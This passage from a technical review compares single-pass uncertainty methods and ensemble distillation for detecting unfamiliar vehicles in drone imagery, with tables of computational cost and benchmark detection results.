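The network predicts the class with the highest score. If even that score is low, the object is far from every known class. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so DUQ can reject every known class at once. *probly* (2026), a software library of uncertainty methods, sets n to 512 and the length scale σ to 0.1. With those values, an average squared difference of 0.01 gives a score of 0.61, and a difference of 0.09 gives a score of 0.01.

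Training pulls each image towards its own centroid and pushes it away from the others, while each centroid follows a running average of its class. To prevent collapse, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the training loss:

λ × ( ‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1 )²

The gradient measures how strongly the scores respond to small changes in the image. The penalty grows when the response is too weak or too strong. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that a version that penalised only overly strong responses worked much worse on two-dimensional test data. They describe their explanation for why the two-sided version helps as speculative, because mathematically the features could still collapse in directions that the gradient does not cover.

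The penalty makes larger networks hard to train. Liu and colleagues point out that it can push the correction in a residual block towards zero, so the block does nothing. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training DUQ with a ResNet-50 on two larger image collections did not produce a usable model. Training succeeded when spectral normalisation replaced the penalty, though results still varied widely between runs. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes another replacement, a network whose structure enforces both limits.

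DUQ also gives a single score for both ambiguity between known classes and unfamiliar input. A known tank half hidden by smoke may fall between the "tank" and "truck" centroids. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that, because the score drops so steeply with distance, such an image looks as far from both centroids as an unfamiliar vehicle does. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest that training can move the centroids of easily confused classes closer together, and show this on a simple example, but they offer no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

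### DDU

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), from Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the ordinary softmax layer and adds a separate check on the features. The designer trains a residual network with spectral normalisation, runs the training images through it once more, and records the mean μ and covariance S of the features for each class. Each class then has a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in as many dimensions as there are features. The density of a new object with features h is

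q(h) = Σ_c (share of class c) × N(h; μ_c, S_c)

where N is the Gaussian formula. A low density means that few training images had similar features, so DDU treats it as epistemic uncertainty. It takes the aleatoric part from the entropy of the softmax.

A vehicle with low feature density is unfamiliar, while one with normal feature density but high softmax entropy is probably a known type in a poor image. The system should check density first, because entropy has little meaning for an unfamiliar object. Mukhoti and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data could give the same unfamiliar image low, middling or high entropy.

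With 1,024 features, the software can invert a class's covariance matrix only if the class has more than 1,024 training images. For a rare vehicle type with 200 images, the designer has to share one covariance matrix between classes, add a constant to the diagonal, or first reduce the number of features.

### What the three methods cost

To compute the variance for each object, SNGP multiplies a list of 1,024 numbers by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, which takes about a million multiply-adds. One pass of ResNet-50 on a 224 × 224-pixel image takes about four billion, so for one object the variance step adds about 0.03% to the computation.

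A detector runs its backbone once per frame but may have to score many candidate objects. The table shows the extra work for a network that has 1,024 features and ten classes and stores all numbers in 32 bits. The last column compares the work for 100 objects with that of one ResNet-50 pass.

| Method | Change to training | Extra memory | Multiply-adds per object | 100 objects, share of one pass |
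|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP, one covariance for all classes | Spectral normalisation, new output layer | 4 MB | 1.0 million | 2.6% |
| SNGP, one covariance per class | Same | 42 MB | 10.5 million | 26% |
| DUQ, 512 numbers per centroid | New output layer and loss, gradient penalty | 21 MB | 5.2 million | 13% |
| DDU, one covariance per class | Spectral normalisation, then one pass to fit the Gaussians | 42 MB | 10.5 million | 26% |
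| Ten full dropout passes | Dropout | none | not per object | 900% |

The table leaves out the random Fourier features. They add about a quarter to the first row if the network first reduces its features to 128 numbers, as the image network of Liu and colleagues did. The 2020 version of SNGP kept one covariance per class, while the 2022 mean-field formula uses a single variance per input. Sharing one covariance between classes cuts the work tenfold, which matters little for one object but a good deal for 100.

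Even the most demanding single-pass method in the table should fit on a small board. The 15 milliseconds per image that the small YOLOv8 left free on an Orin NX would probably be enough for these calculations. The memory needed is negligible on a Jetson but too much for the smaller of the two microcontrollers in the TCUQ tests, which has 256 KB of storage. With 128 random features instead of 1,024, the SNGP matrix would take 66 KB.

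The measured overhead is larger than the arithmetic predicts. Liu and colleagues' 2020 paper reports the time per input, in milliseconds, for an image network trained on ten classes of small photographs, the same network trained on 100 classes, and BERT, a language network.

| Method | Ten image classes | 100 image classes | BERT, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 3.9 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
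| SNGP | 6.3 | 6.9 | 17.4 |
| DUQ | 8.7 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 27.1 | 46.8 | 85.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 38.1 | 42.1 | 84.5 |

SNGP took 60% longer than the plain network with ten classes and 33% longer with 100, although 100 classes need ten times as many covariance matrices. Software probably explains most of the extra time. Spectral normalisation alone added 1.3 milliseconds in the ten-class test, but a fielded network can store its rescaled weights and skip that step. The timings are also rough, because the plain network took a third longer in the 100-class test even though only its small output layer had changed. Liu and colleagues trained the networks on Google's data-centre chips and did not say which hardware they used for timing, so a buyer should ask for times measured on the actual board.

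### Detection results from the methods' own authors

Mukhoti and colleagues compared all three methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and horses. They used pictures of house numbers as far unfamiliar images and photographs from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as near ones. The figures are AUROC, averaged over 25 training runs.

| Method | Accuracy on known classes | House numbers (far) | CIFAR-100 (near) |
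|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DDU matched the ensemble on far images and did slightly worse on near ones. DUQ did worse than the plain network on both and lost more than a point of accuracy.

SNGP did better in the 2022 tests by Liu and colleagues, where it beat an ensemble of ten on house numbers (0.960 against 0.947) but trailed it on CIFAR-100 (0.902 against 0.914). Another laboratory's plain ensemble scored 0.977 on house numbers with half as many members. That gap between laboratories is larger than most of the differences between methods, and each team ranked its own method at or near the top, so independent comparisons are a better guide.

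The 2020 SNGP paper reported a clearer advantage for SNGP over ensembles, including on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. It used the Dempster-Shafer score and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, so its figures are not comparable with the AUROC values.

Spectral normalisation contributed less than the theory suggests. In 2022 Liu and colleagues also tested the Gaussian process layer without it. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, this version did no worse than full SNGP, with an AUROC of 0.964 on house numbers and 0.902 on images closer to the training data. Spectral normalisation helped a little more when the network had 100 classes to learn, raising the AUROC on house numbers from 0.835 to 0.846. DDU depends more directly on the spacing of its features, since it has no distance-based layer to train alongside them.

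The 2022 tests also included a task that resembles the arrival of new equipment. The network learned to identify ten groups of bacteria from their DNA and was then tested on 60 groups that scientists discovered in later years. SNGP's AUROC was 0.672, an ensemble's 0.671 and a plain network's 0.640. All three are much closer to chance than to the scores on photographs. New military vehicles may likewise resemble older ones more than the house numbers in the photograph tests resembled ships.

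### Why an ensemble and a distance-aware network catch different errors

Liu and colleagues argue that ensembles and distance-awareness improve uncertainty in different ways. Ensemble members mostly disagree near the boundaries between known classes. They can all be confident in the same wrong answer far from the training data, as the depth networks trained indoors were when given scenes of streets and forests.

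One test used 500 two-dimensional points from each of two classes, plus a third cluster that the networks never saw in training. An ensemble of ten networks and a single network run ten times with dropout were both confident about the third cluster. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) was uncertain about it, much like an exact Gaussian process. Uncertainty from the Gaussian process layer without spectral normalisation still followed the class boundary, so spectral normalisation mattered in this test.

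Combining the two approaches should help if they catch different errors. An ensemble of ten SNGP networks scored 0.967 on house numbers and 0.920 on CIFAR-100, better than either method alone. Liu and colleagues recommend the combination wherever computing power allows. A drone using it would again need ten passes for each video frame, unless the networks took turns on successive frames.

Changing the training images achieves a similar gain without slowing the network in use. AugMix trains the network on blends of several distorted copies of each photograph, so that it learns which changes to ignore. A single SNGP network trained this way scored 0.976 on house numbers and 0.925 on CIFAR-100, more than the ensemble of ten SNGP networks without AugMix. When the network was trained on 100 classes, the gain appeared only on house numbers. The distortions must not change the object's type, which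 is easier to ensure for photographs than for radar images.

### Pretrained networks and other architectures

Many modern recognisers are large pretrained transformers fine-tuned on a smaller set of images. In 2020, Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on BERT, a pretrained transformer, which sorted customers' requests to a chatbot into 150 known types. They applied spectral normalisation only to one layer near the output, because pretraining already seemed to preserve distances in the hidden layers and further constraints risked harming accuracy. The AUROC for detecting requests of unknown type was 0.969, compared with 0.897 for plain BERT and 0.964 for an ensemble of ten. A designer might similarly add only SNGP's output layer to a pretrained image network, but a result on text does not show how well it would detect new vehicles.

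The distance-preserving argument relies on residual connections, so networks without them are harder to adapt. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) presents a method that compares features with a set of learned prototypes and works with any architecture. The paper reports better detection than earlier single-pass methods on images and text, but acknowledges that it does not explain theoretically why the method avoids feature collapse.

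Gillis and Trappenberg's survey places DDU and DUQ in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar input, although both need little computation. *probly* includes both, so a designer can try them without coding them from scratch.

### Scores added to a finished network

Several scores for detecting unfamiliar input need only a network's outputs or features, so a buyer can use them on a network that nobody can retrain. The simplest is the highest softmax probability, which requires no extra computation but fails in the ways Lee and Kim's radar test showed.

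The energy score uses the class scores before softmax:

E = −ln Σ exp(s)

Class scores of (10, 0, 0) and (2, −8, −8) have the same gaps between classes, so softmax gives the top class 99.99% in both cases. Their energies are −10 and −2, and the higher value marks the second object as less familiar. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, however, energy scored 0.946 on house numbers and 0.889 on CIFAR-100, almost the same as softmax entropy.

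The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an object's features lie from the nearest class mean, in units of the normal variation in each direction. Suppose one feature usually varies by 2 within a class and another by 0.1. A difference of 1 is half a standard deviation in the first feature and ten in the second, so only the second suggests unfamiliar input. DDU is similar, but it gives each class its own covariance and constrains the features during training. Mukhoti and colleagues note that the original Mahalanobis method, which used an unconstrained network, needed to combine several layers, tune on sample unfamiliar images and slightly alter each input to get competitive results. Altering the input requires a gradient calculation and a second forward pass, so that version is not single-pass.

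A nearest-neighbour score does not assume Gaussian features and measures the distance to the closest stored training images. It suits classes whose features form several clusters, such as a vehicle seen from the front and from the side. Its compute and memory use grow with the number of stored images. With 10,000 images and 1,024 features, the comparison takes about 10 million multiply-adds per object and 41 MB of memory, about the same as DDU with ten classes. Storing only a few hundred representative images would reduce both.

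All the feature-based scores depend on the network's features separating unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. If the network maps a bulldozer onto the features of a tank, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances will both be small, so neither will flag the bulldozer as unfamiliar.

### Evidential heads

An evidential head makes the network report how much evidence it has for each class, as well as which class it favours. For each of K classes the network outputs an amount of evidence e, which cannot be negative. The rest is arithmetic:

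S = Σ (e + 1), p = (e + 1) / S, u = K / S

Here p is the probability of a class and u is the overall uncertainty.

| Evidence for tank, truck, howitzer | Probabilities | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 13.5, 13.5, 0 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |

The second row describes an ambiguous image of known types, and the third an object the network has learned nothing about. An unfamiliar vehicle should ideally produce the third row, but nothing in the design ensures this, because no part of the calculation measures distance from the training data. Training adds a penalty for evidence for wrong classes, but only on training images. If the features have collapsed, the bulldozer would receive the same evidence as the tank.

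The most recent detector version, Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues' *Ev-YOLO* (September 2026), puts evidential heads on the nano version of YOLOv8. The standard detector locates each edge of a box by spreading probability over 16 possible distances. Ev-YOLO instead collects evidence for each distance, which gives an uncertainty for every edge. For the label, it collects evidence for and against each class separately. Ev-YOLO caps the penalty on box evidence at a tenth of its full weight, because training collapsed at full weight.

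The detector was trained on 6,481 street images from KITTI, a German driving dataset, and tested on 1,000 others. Without retraining, it was then tested on nuScenes, another driving dataset, and on MUSES, which includes bad weather. Box AUROC in the table is the probability that a wrongly placed box gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one.

| | KITTI | nuScenes | MUSES |
|---|---|---|---|
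| Average precision, YOLOv8 | 91.0 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Average precision, Ev-YOLO | 86.3 | 17.3 | 6.7 |
| Box AUROC, YOLOv8 entropy | 0.791 | 0.885 | 0.828 |
| Box AUROC, Ev-YOLO entropy | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| Box AUROC, Ev-YOLO evidence score u | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.953 |

Ev-YOLO identified misplaced boxes much better than the standard detector, but its precision on familiar streets was almost five points lower. Ordinary entropy worked better in all three tests than the evidence score the method is named after, so the improvement seems to come from the new training loss. Both detectors had nearly stopped working on MUSES, where a warning that most of their boxes were wrong would have been useful.

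Ev-YOLO's confidence was also better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.005 against 0.034 on KITTI and a wider gap on the other datasets. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues caution that part of this improvement comes from mild underconfidence, and that the uncertainty estimates are less robust for labels than for boxes. The tests covered only cars and pedestrians, both familiar classes, so they do not show whether the detector would flag a new type of vehicle. The paper reports no running times, but the detector adds few outputs, so the slowdown should be small, as it was for the evidential depth network on the AGX Orin.

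A detector may discard an unfamiliar vehicle before any score in this section can be applied. YOLOv8, for example, gives each class its own yes-or-no probability and drops a box when all of them are low. The designer can lower the threshold for keeping boxes, but then more boxes need scoring. With 300 boxes per frame and one covariance per class, SNGP or DDU would need about three billion multiply-adds, or nearly 80% of a ResNet-50 pass. Sharing one covariance across classes would reduce that to about 8%.

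## Can one network be trained to reproduce an ensemble's uncertainty?

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger network or an ensemble, the teacher. Engineers train the ensemble on a server, record its predictions on a set of images, and train a student of ordinary size to match them. This method suits drones because the aircraft carries only the student, which needs one forward pass per image.

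Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, timed an ensemble of five image networks and two kinds of student network trained from it. On a data-centre card, the ensemble took about 11.1 seconds to process 10,000 small photographs, and the students took 2.2 and 2.3. Training a student took longer than training a plain network, about 660 seconds per run through the training images compared with 130, presumably because the ensemble's five networks had to process every image too. If all the networks train for the same number of runs, training the ensemble and then a student takes about ten times as long as training one plain network. An armed force would need that time again whenever it retrained the system on images of a new vehicle.

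### Copying the average

The usual form of distillation gives the student the ensemble's averaged prediction p̄ as its target. For each training image the loss is

L = −Σ p̄(c) ln q(c)

where q(c) is the student's probability for class c. The loss is smallest when the student's list of probabilities equals the ensemble's average.

Such a student keeps part of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, distilled ten networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes into one. An ordinary single network was right 75.9% of the time, the ensemble 79.0% and the student 77.0%. The student was also the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.016, against 0.023 for the ensemble and 0.048 for the single network. The student kept much less of the ensemble's calibration on CIFAR-100, where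 Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, measured an error of 0.093 for a single network, 0.012 for an ensemble of 100 and 0.082 for the student.

A student network trained on an ensemble's averaged prediction cannot reproduce the members' disagreement, because averaging removes it. If some members predict tank and others predict truck, the average can be (0.5, 0.5), the same target the student gets when every member gives each class 0.5. The student can report only the entropy of its single prediction, so its uncertainty may be the same for an unfamiliar vehicle as for a familiar one in smoke.

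### Copying the spread with a Dirichlet distribution

Malinin and colleagues proposed distilling the whole set of member predictions into a student network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw from this distribution is a list of class probabilities that represents one ensemble member's prediction.

A Dirichlet distribution over K classes has K positive parameters α(c), which sum to α₀. The average draw gives class c the probability α(c)/α₀, and draws cluster more tightly around that average as α₀ grows. The student computes α(c) = exp(s(c)) from its class scores s(c), so it needs no extra outputs and its average prediction is the usual softmax output. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged but changes α₀, which lets the student represent how much the ensemble members disagree. An evidential head also produces a Dirichlet distribution, but it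 learns from the labels rather than from an ensemble.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train M networks as an ordinary deep ensemble.
2. Run every member on every training image and store the M lists of probabilities.
3. Train the student so that the stored lists are as likely as possible under its Dirichlet distribution.
4. In use, run the student once and calculate the uncertainty from α.

If p_m(c) is member m's probability for class c, the loss for one image in step 3 is

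L = −ln Γ(α₀) + Σ_c ln Γ(α(c)) − (1/M) Σ_m Σ_c (α(c) − 1) ln p_m(c)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers. The first two terms keep the total probability at 1, and the last rewards the student for placing its distribution where the members' predictions lie.

The uncertainty in step 4 follows from a formula, so the student does not have to draw samples. The total is the entropy of the average prediction, as for an ensemble. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of a draw,

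−Σ_c (α(c)/α₀) × [ψ(α(c) + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

where ψ, the digamma function, is the slope of ln Γ. Subtracting this from the total gives the mutual information.

For the three members that split between tank and truck, the loss is smallest at about α = (0.91, 0.91). Draws from this Dirichlet distribution have an average entropy of 0.487, which leaves a mutual information of 0.206, somewhat below the ensemble's 0.245. For the three undecided members, the loss keeps falling as both values of α grow, and at α = (50, 50) the mutual information is down to 0.005. The student can therefore distinguish the two cases, though a Dirichlet distribution only approximates the pattern of the members' predictions. On unfamiliar images, Malinin and colleagues found that their student's uncertainty was higher than the ensemble's, and they suggest that the members' predictions may form clusters or curves that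 a Dirichlet distribution cannot represent.

### Training difficulties and proxy targets

At the start of training, the student's distribution is centered where all classes are about equally likely, while the members' predictions on training images are close to certain. The two hardly overlap, so the loss is a poor guide for training. Malinin and colleagues softened both by dividing the class scores by a temperature, which they lowered gradually from 10 to 1. A gap of 5 between two class scores gives 99.3% confidence at a temperature of 1 and 62% at 10. Initial temperatures below 5 did not work well. The researchers also mixed a tiny amount of a uniform distribution into each member's probabilities, because the loss is undefined if rounding turns one of them into zero.

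Even with that recipe, the method can fail. Wang and colleagues used it on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset with a pretrained ResNet-50, and the student reached 80.4% accuracy, against 91.6% for a plain network. When they gave the student the same settings as their other students, its accuracy fell to 61.2%. The recipe worked on VGG-16, an older design, where the student reached 91.1%.

The problem gets worse with many classes. The loss uses ln p, which changes as much between one in a million and one in ten thousand as between 1% and 100%. Ryabinin and colleagues showed that training the student then focuses on matching the members' tiny probabilities for plainly wrong classes. On ImageNet, the original loss did not begin to converge.

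They replaced the stored predictions with one target distribution per image, a proxy Dirichlet. Its average is the ensemble's average p̄, and its concentration comes from

β₀ = (K − 1) / ( 2 Σ_c p̄(c) × [ln p̄(c) − average over members of ln p_m(c)] )

The sum in the denominator measures disagreement, so β₀ is small when members differ and grows without limit as they converge. For the three split members, β₀ is 1.47. The target for each class is β(c) = p̄(c) × β₀ + 1, where the added 1 stabilises training. The student minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on the order of comparison. The problem with tiny probabilities remains in the usual order, but the reverse order puts the weight on the likely classes. With these changes, the ImageNet student trained successfully and reached 77.1% accuracy.

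A classifier for ten vehicle types should not need the proxy for the reason ImageNet did, but the proxy might still help with stability, which was the problem in the ResNet-50 test.

### Other kinds of student

*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) keeps the members' predictions separate. The student is built like a sub-ensemble, with one head per ensemble member, but each head learns to reproduce its member's predictions instead of the labels. Training starts with a single head that learns to match the ensemble's average prediction. Once that head has converged, the designer copies it for each member and trains the copies further, because training all the heads from the start sometimes failed.

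The computation grows with the number of heads. Hydra imitated 50 small networks trained on CIFAR-10 using 13% of the ensemble's operations, but that was still 6.7 times as many as one network uses. These figures imply that each head takes about 12% of one network's operations, so a version with five heads would need about 1.5 times as many operations as one network.

*Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation* (2022) criticises Hydra's multi-stage training and the limits it puts on the student's design. It proposes a variant with a loss term that rewards differences between heads.

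A simpler student predicts the spread directly. *DUDES* (Landgraf, Wursthorn and colleagues, 2023) tested this on street scenes in which a network labels every pixel. The teacher was an ensemble of ten networks, and the target for each pixel was the standard deviation of the members' probabilities for the predicted class. This is 0.33 for the three members that split between tank and truck, and 0 for the three undecided ones. The student has the usual head trained on the labels and a second head, with a single output, trained to match the target. The second head added 257 weights to a network of 12 million. On a desktop RTX 3090 card, the student took 18.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 18.3 for a plain network and 217.1 for the ensemble.

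The student's average uncertainty over all classes was 0.108, close to the teacher's 0.106. The match was worst for five vehicle classes (trucks, buses, trains, motorcycles and bicycles), where the two differed by 0.028 on average. An earlier student by Holder and Shafique, trained to reproduce the spread for all 19 classes instead of only the predicted one, did worse, with half its teacher's uncertainty for trains.

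With DUDES, the student can also start from pretrained weights, although the ensemble's members cannot. A pretrained student's predictions overlapped with the correct labels by 73.8%, against 71.3% for the ensemble. A plain pretrained network reached 73.7%, so the student's advantage comes from pretraining rather than from the teacher.

Wang and colleagues' student predicts a range for each class, from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives it. With the three split members, both tank and truck range from 0.1 to 0.9. The student represents these ranges with one probability per class, the width of each range, and a number that gives the position of the probabilities within the ranges, which makes 21 outputs for ten classes. Its epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible for a list of probabilities within the ranges. Here the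 highest is 0.693, at (0.5, 0.5), and the lowest is 0.325, at (0.9, 0.1), so the uncertainty is 0.368. Three identical members would give ranges of zero width and an uncertainty of 0. Wang and colleagues expect that training may become unstable with 100 or more classes, because most of the ranges are then close to zero.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, treat the members as random draws from a Gaussian process. For an output that is a single number, such as a distance, a member's answer to image x is

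f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x) · z

The student supplies the average μ and a short list Φ that describes how answers vary at x, while z is a list of random numbers. To imitate another member, the software draws a new z and repeats only the multiplication that uses it. Park and colleagues report better uncertainty estimates than those from Hydra and Dirichlet students. They argue that Hydra loses disagreement between members because fitting each head's weights as fixed quantities biases the result. A detector would need a similar method for its boxes, whose edges are measurements rather than classes. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extends the Dirichlet method to such outputs, using the Normal-Wishart distribution instead.

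### Members agree on the images they trained on

All these students learn what the ensemble does on the images used for distillation, normally the ensemble's own training images. Malinin and colleagues point out that members usually disagree less on those images than on new ones, because every member has already fitted them. The student therefore sees few examples of the strong disagreement that an unfamiliar target is supposed to cause, and has to extrapolate.

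Malinin and colleagues trained 100 networks on an artificial task, separating three spirals of points in a plane, then distilled them into a Dirichlet student. The ensemble's mutual information was high everywhere outside the spirals. The student's matched it near the data but had patches of low uncertainty further out, where a point unlike any in training would be mistaken for a familiar one.

Tran and colleagues measured how much disagreement remained after distillation. On CIFAR-10 test photographs, average mutual information was 0.106 for the ensemble of 50, 0.028 for the Dirichlet student and 0.007 for Hydra. These photographs were of familiar classes, so low disagreement is not in itself a failure, and a score that is too low everywhere could still rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones. But on unfamiliar pictures of house numbers, the students' values differed from the ensemble's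 by an average of 0.39 and 0.36. Tran and colleagues did not report how well either student detected those pictures.

The detection figures are AUROC scores from Malinin and colleagues, who trained a VGG-16 network on three sets of small photographs and tested it on images from other sets. Scores for the plain network and the student trained on the ensemble's average use entropy, while those for the ensemble and the Dirichlet student use mutual information. LSUN contains photographs of rooms and outdoor scenes, and TinyImageNet covers 200 classes of everyday objects.

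| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Plain network | Ensemble of 100 | Student of the average | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.913 | 0.944 | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.889 | 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.756 | 0.884 | 0.738 | 0.838 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
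| TinyImageNet | LSUN | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.788 | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.753 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the student trained on the ensemble's average prediction did worse than a plain network, even though it classified familiar images more accurately. The Dirichlet student trained on CIFAR-100 recovered about 60% of the ensemble's advantage over the plain network. The ensemble had 100 members, but the student showed no clear gain from learning from more than 20, though 20 worked better than five.

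The hardest case in the ImageNet tests was ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside the thousand classes that networks tend to mistake for one of them. The plain network's AUROC was 0.507, hardly better than chance. The ensemble scored 0.627 on a measure of disagreement, the Dirichlet student 0.532 and the student trained on the ensemble's average prediction 0.484. Ryabinin and colleagues also scored the proxy Dirichlet distributions, calculated from the ensemble's predictions on the test images, and got 0.629, so the Dirichlet form did not reduce detection on these images. The Dirichlet student did worse because it could not predict the ensemble's output on objects unlike its training images. ImageNet-O is a closer match than photographs of rooms to the problem of detecting a new armoured vehicle that looks like a known one.

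The most recent results are more favourable, but they come from an easier test. Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, tested them on images of house numbers, and averaged the results over 15 runs.

| Method and score | VGG-16 | ResNet-50, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, entropy | 0.894 | 0.936 |
| Ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 0.915 | 0.949 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.900 | 0.895 |
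| Student of the average, entropy | 0.911 | 0.940 |
| Dirichlet student, mutual information | 0.909 | 0.868 |
| Student with ranges, epistemic uncertainty | 0.936 | 0.967 |

The student with ranges beat its teacher, by 0.072 on ResNet-50 when both used their measure of disagreement. A student that only copied the ensemble could not do that, so its score must depend partly on something else, perhaps how its features respond to unusual images. This could also explain why neither this student nor the Dirichlet student improved consistently with a larger teacher, although the ensemble itself detected house numbers better as it grew from 5 to 30 members. A buyer should test such a student as a new detector, because evidence that the ensemble works is only weak evidence that the student does.

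### Which images to distil on

The remedies all add images on which the ensemble's members disagree, and they differ in what they assume the drone will meet.

The mildest option is to hold back some of the labelled images, train the ensemble without them, and distil on those, as Park and colleagues recommend. In their theory, under certain smoothness conditions, the student's error on a new image is at most its error on the nearest distillation image plus a constant times the distance between the two. The guarantee therefore weakens steadily as targets become less familiar. Held-back images contain the same vehicle types as the rest, so the student learns from them how ensemble members differ on hard views of known types. Holding them back also leaves fewer images to train the ensemble on, which matters when a type has only a few hundred.

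A designer can also increase disagreement within the ensemble by distorting the training images with noise, blur or changes of contrast and running the ensemble on the distorted versions. Malinin and colleagues shifted, flipped and rotated the student's images but paired them with the ensemble's predictions on the originals, which teaches the student to give the same answer despite the distortion and adds no disagreement. Using distorted images to represent unfamiliar targets assumes that those targets look like degraded pictures of familiar ones. That may hold for a damaged tank or a dusty lens but is doubtful for a new vehicle in clear view.

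Students can also be trained on auxiliary images, which show different objects from the main training set. The last column of Malinin and colleagues' table reports students trained this way, with CIFAR-100 as the extra set for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 for the others. With the extra images, students trained on CIFAR-100 recovered 85% to 89% of the ensemble's advantage. The images did not help students trained on TinyImageNet, whose detection of CIFAR-100 photographs fell slightly, from 0.767 to 0.753. The extra images need no labels, even to mark which are unfamiliar, because the ensemble's predictions supply the target. Recordings from earlier flights would serve, since they contain many tractors, sheds and civilian trucks. A student trained on them should do well where the next operation resembles the last, but the recordings cannot include equipment that the enemy has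 not yet fielded.

Synthetic images could fill that gap. In the spiral example, Malinin and colleagues placed a thick ring of artificial points around the two-dimensional data, ran the ensemble on them and added the results to the student's training. The patches of false confidence disappeared, and the error rate on familiar points barely changed (12.47% before and 12.50% after). But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 dimensions, and no practical number of images could surround a training set in that space. A designer would have to choose what to generate, such as computer renderings of vehicles left off the training list. The renderings would also have to resemble real sensor images. Otherwise, the ensemble's members may disagree because a picture looks artificial, and the student will learn to flag artificial pictures.

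*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, 2025) trains a single model to predict how much an ensemble would vary, without training or running the ensemble. The training targets are calculated similarities between inputs. The method can also refine its estimates using unlabelled images from the place of operation, or distorted ones, and it makes the same assumptions about them.

No choice of training images can teach the student to flag an input that the ensemble would not flag. If all the members assign an unfamiliar object to the same known class, as the digit networks did with the letter "I", the student learns to make the same error.

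## How much detection of unfamiliar targets is lost by avoiding ensembles and sampling?

The loss depends on how the input differs from the training data. When unfamiliar targets look very different from the training targets, the best single-pass methods detect them almost as well as an ensemble. When they look similar, the ranking of the methods changes from test to test. On blurred or badly lit images of known targets, ensembles and dropout usually give better estimates of their own errors than single-pass methods. That advantage shrinks as the tests become more realistic, and it disappeared in a test on a detector small enough for a drone.

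Comparisons by other researchers are a better guide than developers' own results, but few are by people with no stake in the outcome. Lakshminarayanan, who helped invent deep ensembles, co-wrote the 2019 benchmark in which they performed best. The main comparison of single-pass methods includes a method its lead author developed.

### Degraded images of known targets

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The objects still belonged to types the networks had been trained on, so a good method's confidence would fall as fast as its accuracy. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so an error of 0.110 means a gap of 11 percentage points. The upper quartile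 is the error that a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

| Method | Work per image | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 pass | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 pass | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 1 pass, last layer repeated | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
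| Full dropout | 128 passes | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 10 passes | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides every class score by one number, which engineers choose using familiar images, so it adds almost no onboard computation. On CIFAR-10 it recovered 87% of the ensemble's advantage over the plain network at the median and 61% at the upper quartile. On ImageNet, a harder task, it recovered 43% and 32%. Its gap with the ensemble was widest on the worst images, where an operator most needs an accurate confidence estimate.

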